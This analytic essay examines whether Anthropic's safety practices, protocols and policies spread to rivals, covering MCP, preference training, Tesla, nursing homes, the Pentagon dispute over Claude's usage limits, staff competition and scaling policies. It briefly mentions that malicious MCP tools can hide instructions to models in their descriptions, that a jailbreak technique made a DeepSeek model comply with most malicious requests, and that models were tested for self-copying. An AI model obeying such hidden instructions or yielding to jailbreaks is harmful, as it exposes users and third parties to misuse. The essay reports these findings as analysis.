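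A common format saves more work as the number of assistants and tools grows. Connecting five assistants to 200 tools separately would take 1,000 connections. With a common format, each assistant and each tool needs one piece of software, or 205 in all. OpenAI had already tried to build a collection of outside tools with its ChatGPT plugins in 2023, but it wound them down the following year. Tool makers had limited reason to write software that worked with only one company's assistant.

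OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, four months after Anthropic released it. Google DeepMind followed in April, when Demis Hassabis called MCP a good protocol that was rapidly becoming an open standard. Microsoft added it to its products that spring. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software projects. The transfer reassured rivals that Anthropic could not later change the protocol to suit itself.

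At the time of the transfer, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, and a business software company that wants AI agents to use its product would now find it hard to justify a private alternative.

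The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the clearest case of rivals adopting something Anthropic made. The dates are public, OpenAI and Google kept the original name, and Anthropic was still much smaller than Google. But the need for a connector was obvious, and another company would probably have supplied one within a year or two. MCP is also mainly a convenience. It makes AI agents more capable by giving them access to email, files and payment systems, which also gives them new ways to do damage.

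MCP's safeguards have spread less well than the protocol itself. The first version gave remote servers no standard way to check who was connecting, and its developers added one in March 2025. Security researchers soon showed that a malicious tool could hide instructions to the model in its own description. The specification tells developers to get a user's consent before a model runs a tool, but also states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Each company that adopts MCP decides how often to ask its users for permission, and these interruptions make a product less pleasant to use.

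### Why safeguards are harder to share

When Google supports MCP, more companies write MCP servers, which OpenAI's customers can also use. Each new adopter therefore makes the format more valuable to the others. When one company adopts an expensive safeguard, its rivals benefit too, but they get most of that benefit even if they don't adopt the safeguard themselves.

Suppose each of five labs can adopt a safeguard at a cost of 10. Each adoption reduces the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth 4 to every lab. If all five adopt it, each spends 10 and receives 20. But a lab that drops the safeguard saves 10 and loses only 4, so without outside pressure they may all drop it. If a free tool lowers the cost to 3, each lab gains by adopting the safeguard even if no other lab does. Publishing a safety method can therefore change rivals' behaviour without changing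 their motives, if it removes most of the cost.

Research has greatly reduced the computing needed for Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests. The version it described in early 2025 added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. A year later it described one that added about 1 per cent. A rival that used the newer design would still lose some sales when the filter blocked legitimate biologists, and published engineering cannot completely eliminate those losses.

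The published safety method that has spread furthest also made models easier to sell. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, described a way to use human preferences to train AI systems toward goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times its size that was not. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, and the other leading developers adopted it or close variants.

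This safety method spread in almost exactly the same way as Let's Encrypt and MCP, and it made chatbots less likely to insult people or help with crimes. It also turned language models into a product with hundreds of millions of users and drew a great deal of money into the race to improve them. Safety methods that spread because they are commercially useful can therefore also speed up the AI industry.

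Meta's training of Llama 2, a major product, is a documented case of a rival using Anthropic's safety work. In 2022 Anthropic released a large collection of human judgements about which of two AI answers was more helpful or less harmful. Meta used about 44,000 of the harmlessness comparisons to train the model that scored Llama 2's answers for safety, and named Anthropic as the source in its July 2023 paper on the models. Anthropic's contribution was small compared with the more than 1.4 million comparisons Meta had collected itself, and Meta would almost certainly have trained a safety model without Anthropic's help.

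In December 2022, Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces many human judgements with a model's own, guided by a written list of principles. In its report on the V3 model two years later, DeepSeek said it had used this approach and credited it with better performance on open-ended tasks, where a program cannot simply check the answer. The method saves the expense of hiring people to compare answers, whichever principles are on the list.

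In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting round safeguards to test R1-0528, a later DeepSeek model built on V3. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre was assessing a foreign competitor of American companies, and R1-0528 had been trained further after V3. Even so, DeepSeek had clearly adopted Anthropic's method without making its models as resistant to misuse as Anthropic's.

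## Competition for customers

Customers spread a practice directly when they buy from a newcomer that follows it. Incumbents lose sales, work out why, and copy the practice to win the customers back. They don't need to share the newcomer's values to do this.

Competition for customers spreads a practice only if buyers can see it and benefit from it. Someone choosing a car can read its range in the brochure and will notice within a month if the figure was wrong, but cannot check how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the braking software. If the software fails, the victim may be a cyclist who had no say in the purchase. A manufacturer that spends more on testing therefore has to charge customers for something they cannot see and that partly benefits other people.

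### Tesla and the electric car

Tesla, founded in California in 2003, is the usual example of a newcomer that changed an old industry by selling a better product. Bob Lutz, then vice-chairman of General Motors, told the *New Yorker* in 2009 that GM's experts had said usable lithium-ion batteries were ten years away until Tesla announced its first car. Lutz used the news to win support for the Chevrolet Volt, a plug-in hybrid. This is very direct evidence of Tesla's influence because it comes from a rival executive involved in the decision. He gave his account within a few years and had little to gain by flattering a competitor.

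Tesla's sales also gave other carmakers a reason to build electric cars. Its Model S saloon arrived in 2012, and in 2016 about 325,000 people reserved a Model 3 in the first week. By 2020 Jaguar, Audi, Porsche and Mercedes were selling long-range electric cars to the buyers Tesla had been attracting.

But governments were also pushing carmakers towards electric cars. California had required large carmakers to sell some zero-emission vehicles since the 1990s, China introduced quotas in 2019, and the European Union tightened its limits on average emissions in 2020. Volkswagen also needed a new strategy after regulators caught it cheating on diesel tests in 2015. The economist Shanjun Li and colleagues estimated that the federal tax credit accounted for about 40 per cent of American plug-in car sales from 2011 to 2013. Tesla itself would have made a loss in 2020 without the roughly $1.6 billion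 it earned by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that had missed their targets.

The United States later provided a rough test of what Tesla's example could do without subsidies and penalties. Congress ended the tax credit of up to $7,500 on 30 September 2025 and cut the penalty for missing fuel-economy targets to zero. Electric car sales fell by almost half in the following quarter. In December Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion, mostly for its electric business, and dropped the all-electric version of its F-150 pickup. The competitive threat remained, since Tesla was still selling more electric cars in America than any other company.

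Tesla probably influenced the kind of electric car that incumbents built more than the number they sold. Before the Model S, most electric cars were small and had a short range. Afterwards, carmakers competed on range and acceleration, and copied Tesla's practice of updating a car's software over the internet. They also copied its large central touchscreen, which looks impressive in a showroom and costs less than rows of buttons, but drivers have to look away from the road to use it. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, Europe's main crash-testing programme, has withheld its top rating from cars without physical controls for basic functions such as the indicators and wipers.

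### The charging connector

In 2014 Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith, but no large carmaker adopted its charging plug. In November 2022 Tesla published the plug's design and renamed it the North American Charging Standard. At the time, almost every other company selling electric cars in the United States used a rival plug, CCS. Ford agreed to switch to Tesla's plug in May 2023, and General Motors followed two weeks later. By February 2024 Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and Stellantis had also agreed.

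The plug had been smaller and lighter than CCS for a decade, but Tesla was now offering other companies' drivers the use of its chargers, about 12,000 of them in Ford's case. Tesla operated roughly 60 per cent of the fast-charging points in the country. A 2023 survey by the research firm J.D. Power found that drivers failed to charge on about one in five visits to other public chargers. Ford's customers had experienced this problem, and Ford could fix it without building its own chargers.

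Federal money had helped to open Tesla's network. In February 2023, the White House announced that Tesla would make 7,500 chargers available to all drivers. The order in which companies switched also resembles the threshold model. Once the two biggest American carmakers had switched, a smaller carmaker that kept CCS risked being left with a plug that new charging stations might not support.

Carmakers abandoned a charging standard they had helped create within nine months, because their customers would benefit at once and Tesla had already paid for the chargers. Few safety practices offer both an immediate benefit to customers and infrastructure that another company has already paid for.

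### Software tested on other road users

Tesla set a more contested example with driver assistance. In October 2020 it began letting selected customers use unfinished software called Full Self-Driving, which steered through city streets while the owner supervised. Two years later, when the price had reached $15,000, it offered the software to every North American owner who had paid for it. Waymo, Google's sister company, had used trained employees to supervise its test cars. Tesla's approach gave the company far more driving data and customers early access, while pedestrians and other drivers bore part of the risk.

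In 2019, a Tesla using an earlier system, Autopilot, ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. It also argues that cars using its software crash less often per mile than the average American car, but that average includes older cars and more dangerous roads.

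Incumbents in the United States mostly declined to follow Tesla. General Motors and Ford limited their hands-free systems to mapped main roads and used a camera to check that the driver was watching. Chinese carmakers followed Tesla much more closely, although a fierce price war at home gave them their own reasons to advertise new features. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its assistance system handed back control, killing three people. Because buyers had been willing to pay for unfinished driver-assistance software, manufacturers kept testing it on them until the following month, when China's industry ministry told them to stop.

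### A test in nursing homes

Tesla is a single company, and nobody can observe how the car industry would have developed without it. American nursing homes allow a better comparison because there are thousands of them in hundreds of local markets, and some are non-profits. Families also find it hard to judge the care, partly because a resident with dementia may be unable to report neglect. Moving out is also difficult.

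Grabowski and Hirth (2003), in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes*, found that a larger non-profit share of the local market improved quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole. Simply comparing areas could mislead, because a prosperous town might attract charitable homes and also have demanding families, and its for-profit homes would then be better for reasons unrelated to their non-profit neighbours. Grabowski and Hirth therefore used instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in non-profit share that are explained by a factor with no separate effect on quality.

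Hirth had suggested in earlier theoretical work how non-profits could improve a rival's care even if families cannot judge it. Families who know they are poor judges choose a non-profit, because no owner can pocket the savings from skimping on care. The for-profit homes are left with customers who are better at spotting bad care, so they lose more business if they neglect residents. In this account, for-profit homes improve because their customers have changed, and they need not admire or imitate the non-profits.

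This is the most direct evidence that a mission-driven provider can raise its competitors' standards through the market, but it supports Anthropic's theory only in part. The method assumes that the chosen factor has no other link to quality, which researchers can argue for but never fully prove. The study also measured the effect of non-profits holding a larger share of a market, not the effect of one company setting an example. And the law forbids non-profits to distribute their profits, which gives families a reason to trust them that does not depend on advertising, whereas Anthropic's shareholders can receive profits.

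For-profit competitors can also influence non-profits. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) studied how nursing facilities classified patients for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which pays more for some categories than others. Non-profits were less likely to put patients in the highest-paying categories. But as for-profits came to dominate a market, both kinds of home used those categories more. Other research on American nursing homes suggests that competition moved spending from clinical care towards hotel services, which families can judge quickly when they visit.

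### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the U.S. Defense Department, a very large customer, objected to one of Anthropic's safety practices, its limits on military use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

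That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with data about citizens. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

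Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

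OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI's reasons were that the contract cited existing law on both and that the company would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and staff. Critics replied that a promise to obey the law adds little where the law is permissive. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo. A few days later, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Both its users and its own staff had criticised the deal, so the change cannot be attributed to customers alone. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the department's terms before the deadline.

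By September the military had largely replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Staff using Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, now had models from OpenAI and xAI. Michael said they liked the new ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had an interest in saying so. Another official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of using it there produced as much as four hours on government systems, though much of that gap came from restrictions on the official platform.

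Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation.

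On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former officials supported the request in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to a later article by Vincent. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under only one of the two laws.

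### Reward and punishment

Some consumers rewarded the refusal, at least briefly. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on 27 February and by another 51 per cent the next day, when the app reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Removals of ChatGPT almost quadrupled in a single day after OpenAI announced its deal.

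It is easy to read too much into these figures. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so a modest number of people could produce a large percentage increase for Claude. Claude had also climbed from 124th in the App Store in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before Hegseth's ultimatum, and Anthropic had just made it easier to import saved information from another chatbot. Lee's data end on 3 March, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described the long-term effect on Anthropic's business as unclear. Still, the jump in removals of ChatGPT is hard to explain without the dispute.

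The government's punishment was more expensive. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about what the government's actions meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. These estimates are probably high, because the company was trying to prove harm. The government also retreated from Hegseth's broadest threat when its lawyers accepted that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Even so, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction,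 the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning investors about the dispute when it published its plans to sell shares.

Some customers rewarded Anthropic's limits, while the department, a more powerful customer, punished them. The two groups affected rivals differently. The department could write its preferred practice into every contract it signed, which DiMaggio and Powell would call coercive pressure from a dominant customer. A supplier of military AI that wants its own limits must now justify them, so "any lawful use" is closer to an industry norm than Anthropic's restrictions are. Consumers could embarrass OpenAI over its deal and may have helped improve the deal's wording, but they cannot check how the military uses the models because the work is classified.

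Customer pressure also depended on who stood to be hurt. Americans who deleted ChatGPT had a personal interest in limits on domestic surveillance, but the people in other countries whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake are not customers in this market.

Anthropic survived the loss partly because its models were good. Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal on 4 March, the day the company received its formal designation. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, the White House discussed working with the company, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly using the model. This partly supports Amodei's view that a leading company can insist on more. A supplier with an ordinary model would have had less to bargain with, and the department replaced even Claude within months.

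### What businesses pay for

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so their preferences matter more to its strategy than a week of app downloads. In 2024 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. Their most common reason for switching to another AI model was security and safety (46 per cent), followed by price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent). Those gaps are small, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. "Security and safety" is also a broad category. It would cover a bank's worries about leaking customer data as well as worries about engineered pandemics, and the first kind is surely more common.

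In Menlo's next survey, in mid-2025, Anthropic led OpenAI in business use of AI models by 32 per cent to 25. Menlo attributed much of the lead to Claude's ability to write computer code, and found that companies which changed models did so mainly for better performance, so the lead may not have been a reward for caution.

Survey answers are weaker evidence than purchases, but purchases rarely isolate safety, since a company that chooses Claude gets its coding ability and its safeguards together. It is easier to predict which safeguards a business would pay for. An AI agent that obeys hidden instructions in an email could send a company's money to a thief, so the company has good reason to ask how well a model resists such tricks, and competing AI developers have reason to improve. A filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen protects all businesses about equally, whichever supplier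 they use, so few would pay extra for it.

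## Competition for staff

Some engineers care a great deal about a pathogen filter that no customer would pay extra for. They also know more about a company's practices than customers do, because they work there or have friends who do. If the people a company needs prefer employers that follow a certain practice, the company must adopt it or pay more to hire them. This pressure is strongest where suitable workers are scarce and can change jobs easily. Both conditions hold in AI research. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has long refused to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

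### Biologists who wanted to publish

In 1976 the biochemist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. They needed molecular biologists, most of whom worked in universities and built their reputations by publishing. In a recorded interview, *Genentech's company policy, Herbert Boyer* (DNA Learning Center), Boyer recalls insisting that the company's young scientists have the right to publish. Swanson was reluctant, but they agreed that patent lawyers would file quickly before publication, so that nobody had to keep a result secret for two years.

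Genentech published its first major result, bacteria that made a human hormone, in *Science* in 1977. The company's own history describes publishing such work as almost unprecedented for the pharmaceutical industry, and credits its papers with attracting later recruits such as Vishva Dixit, who had followed them since the early 1980s and joined in 1997. Merck had drawn academic scientists into its laboratories in the 1930s partly by letting them publish, so Genentech's history overstates the novelty.

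Other large drug companies also came to reward publication, but for a reason unrelated to Genentech. Until the 1970s they mostly found drugs by testing thousands of compounds on animals. As university biologists worked out the mechanisms of disease, companies could search for a compound that acted on a particular enzyme, but to do that they had to keep up with university research. *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1998) measured drug companies' links with public science by counting the papers their scientists wrote with publicly funded researchers. The better-connected companies gave their scientists more encouragement to publish and were better at discovering drugs. These findings are correlations and concern research performance rather than hiring, but they suggest that many drug companies would have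 encouraged publication even if Genentech had never competed with them for scientists.

The best evidence that publication matters in hiring comes from the economist Scott Stern, who asked in a 2004 paper whether scientists accept lower pay in return for the freedom to publish. Comparing average salaries across companies can give the wrong answer, because the companies may hire scientists of different ability. Suppose a gifted biologist turns down $125,000 from a company that forbids publishing and takes $100,000 at one that allows it. The first company then hires an average biologist for $90,000. The company that allows publishing now pays $10,000 more, although its recruit gave up $25,000 to work there.

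Stern surveyed postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person. Offers that allowed publication paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less than the others. The gap appeared only when Stern compared offers made to the same person, and it remained when university jobs were left out. This figure is an average, and Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later found that scientists differ widely in how much extra pay they would want before giving up publication.

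These estimates put a rough price on secrecy. If forbidding publication adds $25,000 to each salary, a company with 400 scientists pays $10 million a year for it, and will keep paying if it thinks the secrets are worth more. Boyer's rule made it easy to choose publication, because a patent already protected the discovery and publishing it then did the company little harm. The norm of publishing has mostly lasted. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the large drug companies' output of papers fell by about 9 per cent between 1995 and 2009, even as their research budgets at least doubled, but they still published around 10,000 a year. Mergers explain part of the fall.

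AI researchers won the same concession from Apple, one of the most secretive companies in the industry. In December 2016 its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference that Apple's researchers could now publish. Academics had been warning for at least a year that the company was losing recruits because of its secrecy. This is probably the clearest case of a technology company changing a practice to attract staff.

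AI companies cannot easily patent the details that make a language model good, and as those details became valuable, the labs began to withhold them. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training methods out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers by six months. Both companies continued to hire excellent researchers. The secrets were worth more to the companies than the salary researchers would have given up for the freedom to publish.

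### What recruits tell the companies they reject

Amodei bases much of his case for the race to the top on Anthropic's recruits. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice, or X, drew them to Anthropic. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in X once a few candidates have told them. He does not say there what X was, which companies responded, or when.

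Confirming the claim would take evidence that a rival lacked a specific practice, dated messages from candidates who turned the rival down for that reason, and a change at the rival soon afterwards. Testimony from inside the rival would be even better, like Lutz's account of how Tesla helped him win support for the Volt. Anthropic could supply some of this evidence by publishing how many recruits named each practice each month. If rivals then adopted the practices that recruits often mentioned, but not those that were equally easy to adopt and rarely mentioned, hiring would be the likely explanation. Otherwise, many other explanations are possible. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain why rival labs have similar safety frameworks.

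A company can also show interest in a practice without adopting it. For example, a recruiter who has lost three candidates over safety might ask for a better slide about the company's safety work rather than changes to the work.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei said that the other companies had all followed Anthropic's scaling policy within a few months. He attributed this to Anthropic's example and did not mention recruits. He also said that other companies "sometimes" do something great and Anthropic follows them.

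The nearest thing to a dated example is the resignation of Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. On 28 May, 11 days after his criticism, OpenAI's board announced a new safety committee, and Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic.

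The timing suggests that losing Leike mattered to OpenAI, but it announced the committee on the day he revealed his new job, so the job cannot have prompted it. OpenAI was also facing a scandal over its treatment of departing staff and had just begun training a new model. The committee looks like nominal adoption because its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would review. Altman left the committee that September.

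### Who moves, and why

The most quoted figures on movement between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Its 2025 report found that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. Counts from public profiles are incomplete, and Anthropic was small two years earlier, so its retention figure covers few people, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

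It is less clear that safety explains Anthropic's appeal to staff. The attractions that Fortune (2025) lists from SignalFire's report include autonomy, open intellectual debate, flexible working and clear career paths. None of these is a safety practice, so a rival could copy all four to improve its workplace without becoming more careful. Fortune also reports that software developers liked Claude, which may also have drawn engineers to the company. Fortune (2024) had earlier described safety itself as a recruiting advantage that might also help the American government hire AI specialists.

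In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly offered some researchers $100 million or more to join Meta. Amodei said on a podcast that several of his staff had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, while Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Both men had an interest in saying so. Fortune (2025) reported that August that Amodei also called the offers unfair to equally skilled colleagues who did not receive one.

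Researchers who stayed at Anthropic could also profit from doing so. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Dubach puts its value at $380 billion in 2026, so a researcher's shares could have grown about sixfold. The Next Web reports that prominent recruits to Meta's superintelligence team later left despite the money, several of them for OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. According to The Next Web, researchers' motives include a sense of mission, computing power, influence over what a lab builds, freedom to work in their own way, and shares acquired before a stock market listing.

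Researchers' stated reasons for joining a company are becoming harder to interpret. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic was asking candidates a blunt question about money. Two former employees said interviews did not include the question in their time, though posts on an anonymous workplace site show that candidates were asked it in 2025. Some candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching. A well-coached applicant who wants the shares knows to talk about the mission, and might well give Amodei a responsible-sounding X when he asks for one.

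Competition for staff also pushes companies to offer other things researchers want, including computing power and a place at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that responsible companies can use their advantage in recruiting to push competitors to improve. In the same interview, he predicted that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would be pleased because they could recruit the people who want to be at the frontier and win. If he is right about both, a company can use hiring to promote caution only while it keeps pace with its rivals.

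### Employees who changed the rules themselves

Staff can also change a practice without leaving. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project then using AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. By then rivals were seeking military work, and Google had shown that it would dismiss protesters, firing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel.

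In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and forbade them to mention the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused anyway, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the non-disparagement promise unless it was mutual. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

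On 4 June, 13 people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, and stop punishing critics through their shares;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
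- let employees discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already met the first request for most former staff. It had announced an anonymous hotline in March, before the dispute began, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October. The last request was the most demanding because it would sometimes protect people who revealed secrets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adopted it that year.

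Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In early July, after a public accusation on the forum LessWrong, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism. He said Anthropic had begun reviewing its standard agreements on 1 June to remove such terms, and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, the company added a similar commitment to its scaling policy.

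By this account, Anthropic, the safety-focused lab, began changing its contracts nine days after OpenAI released its former staff, and told the public a month later. Anthropic had less to correct, because its clause was narrower and did not threaten shares that people had already earned, but it did not lead its rivals on this practice. A few former employees and a journalist got both companies to change, and did so faster than the loss of recruits has in any known case.

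### The drain on rivals

If Anthropic attracts the researchers who care most about safety, its rivals have fewer of them. The economist Albert Hirschman described this danger in schools in 1970. When the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. OpenAI's experience fits the pattern. It broke up Leike's team after he and Ilya Sutskever left, and Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

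Defenders of Anthropic can reply that managers listen to employees partly because they might leave, so a safety researcher with a good alternative has more leverage. But that leverage works only while a company still has such researchers to lose. A rival that has lost all of them no longer needs to adopt a practice to keep them. Karnofsky argued to Wiblin that if everyone as worried as he is avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the outcome would probably be worse. This supports cautious people working at AI companies, but not all at the same one.

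The drain matters less if those who left would have left anyway, or if their former employers can replace them. Kokotajlo resigned without going to another lab, so Anthropic's hiring does not explain all of OpenAI's losses. The supply of safety researchers is also growing. Google DeepMind's team working on the dangers of highly capable AI reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent the previous year and by another 37 per cent since. It did so while competing with Anthropic for many of the same people.

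## Published safety policies: how they spread and how they weakened

Recruits, customers and governments can compare AI developers' precautions more easily if the developers write them down. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards the developer will apply if a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. Amodei has cited this spread as evidence that Anthropic's example influences the industry. In February 2026, however, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards were not ready, which had looked like the most expensive part of its policy.

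### From test to safeguard

The threshold with the greatest practical effect so far concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets it at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic's staff start with quick tests, such as questions about laboratory methods, and run slower trials if the model does well. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent.

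Anthropic could no longer rule out that this improvement put the model over the threshold, so as a precaution it switched on a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Filters check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions, and Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

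Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. While this version was in force, it required Anthropic to wait if the safeguards were not ready.

The tests did not become clearer after that. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It said it could therefore no longer argue that the risk was low, but that passing the tests did not prove the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company in this position can take precautions itself, but it has little evidence to persuade a reluctant rival or government.

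### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, but people at several organizations contributed to the idea behind it. In early 2023 the evaluation group now called METR tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources. Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, worked with METR that year to develop the idea of a scaling policy and pitch it to developers. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led a paper, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, proposing that tests for dangerous capabilities should guide decisions about training and releasing models.

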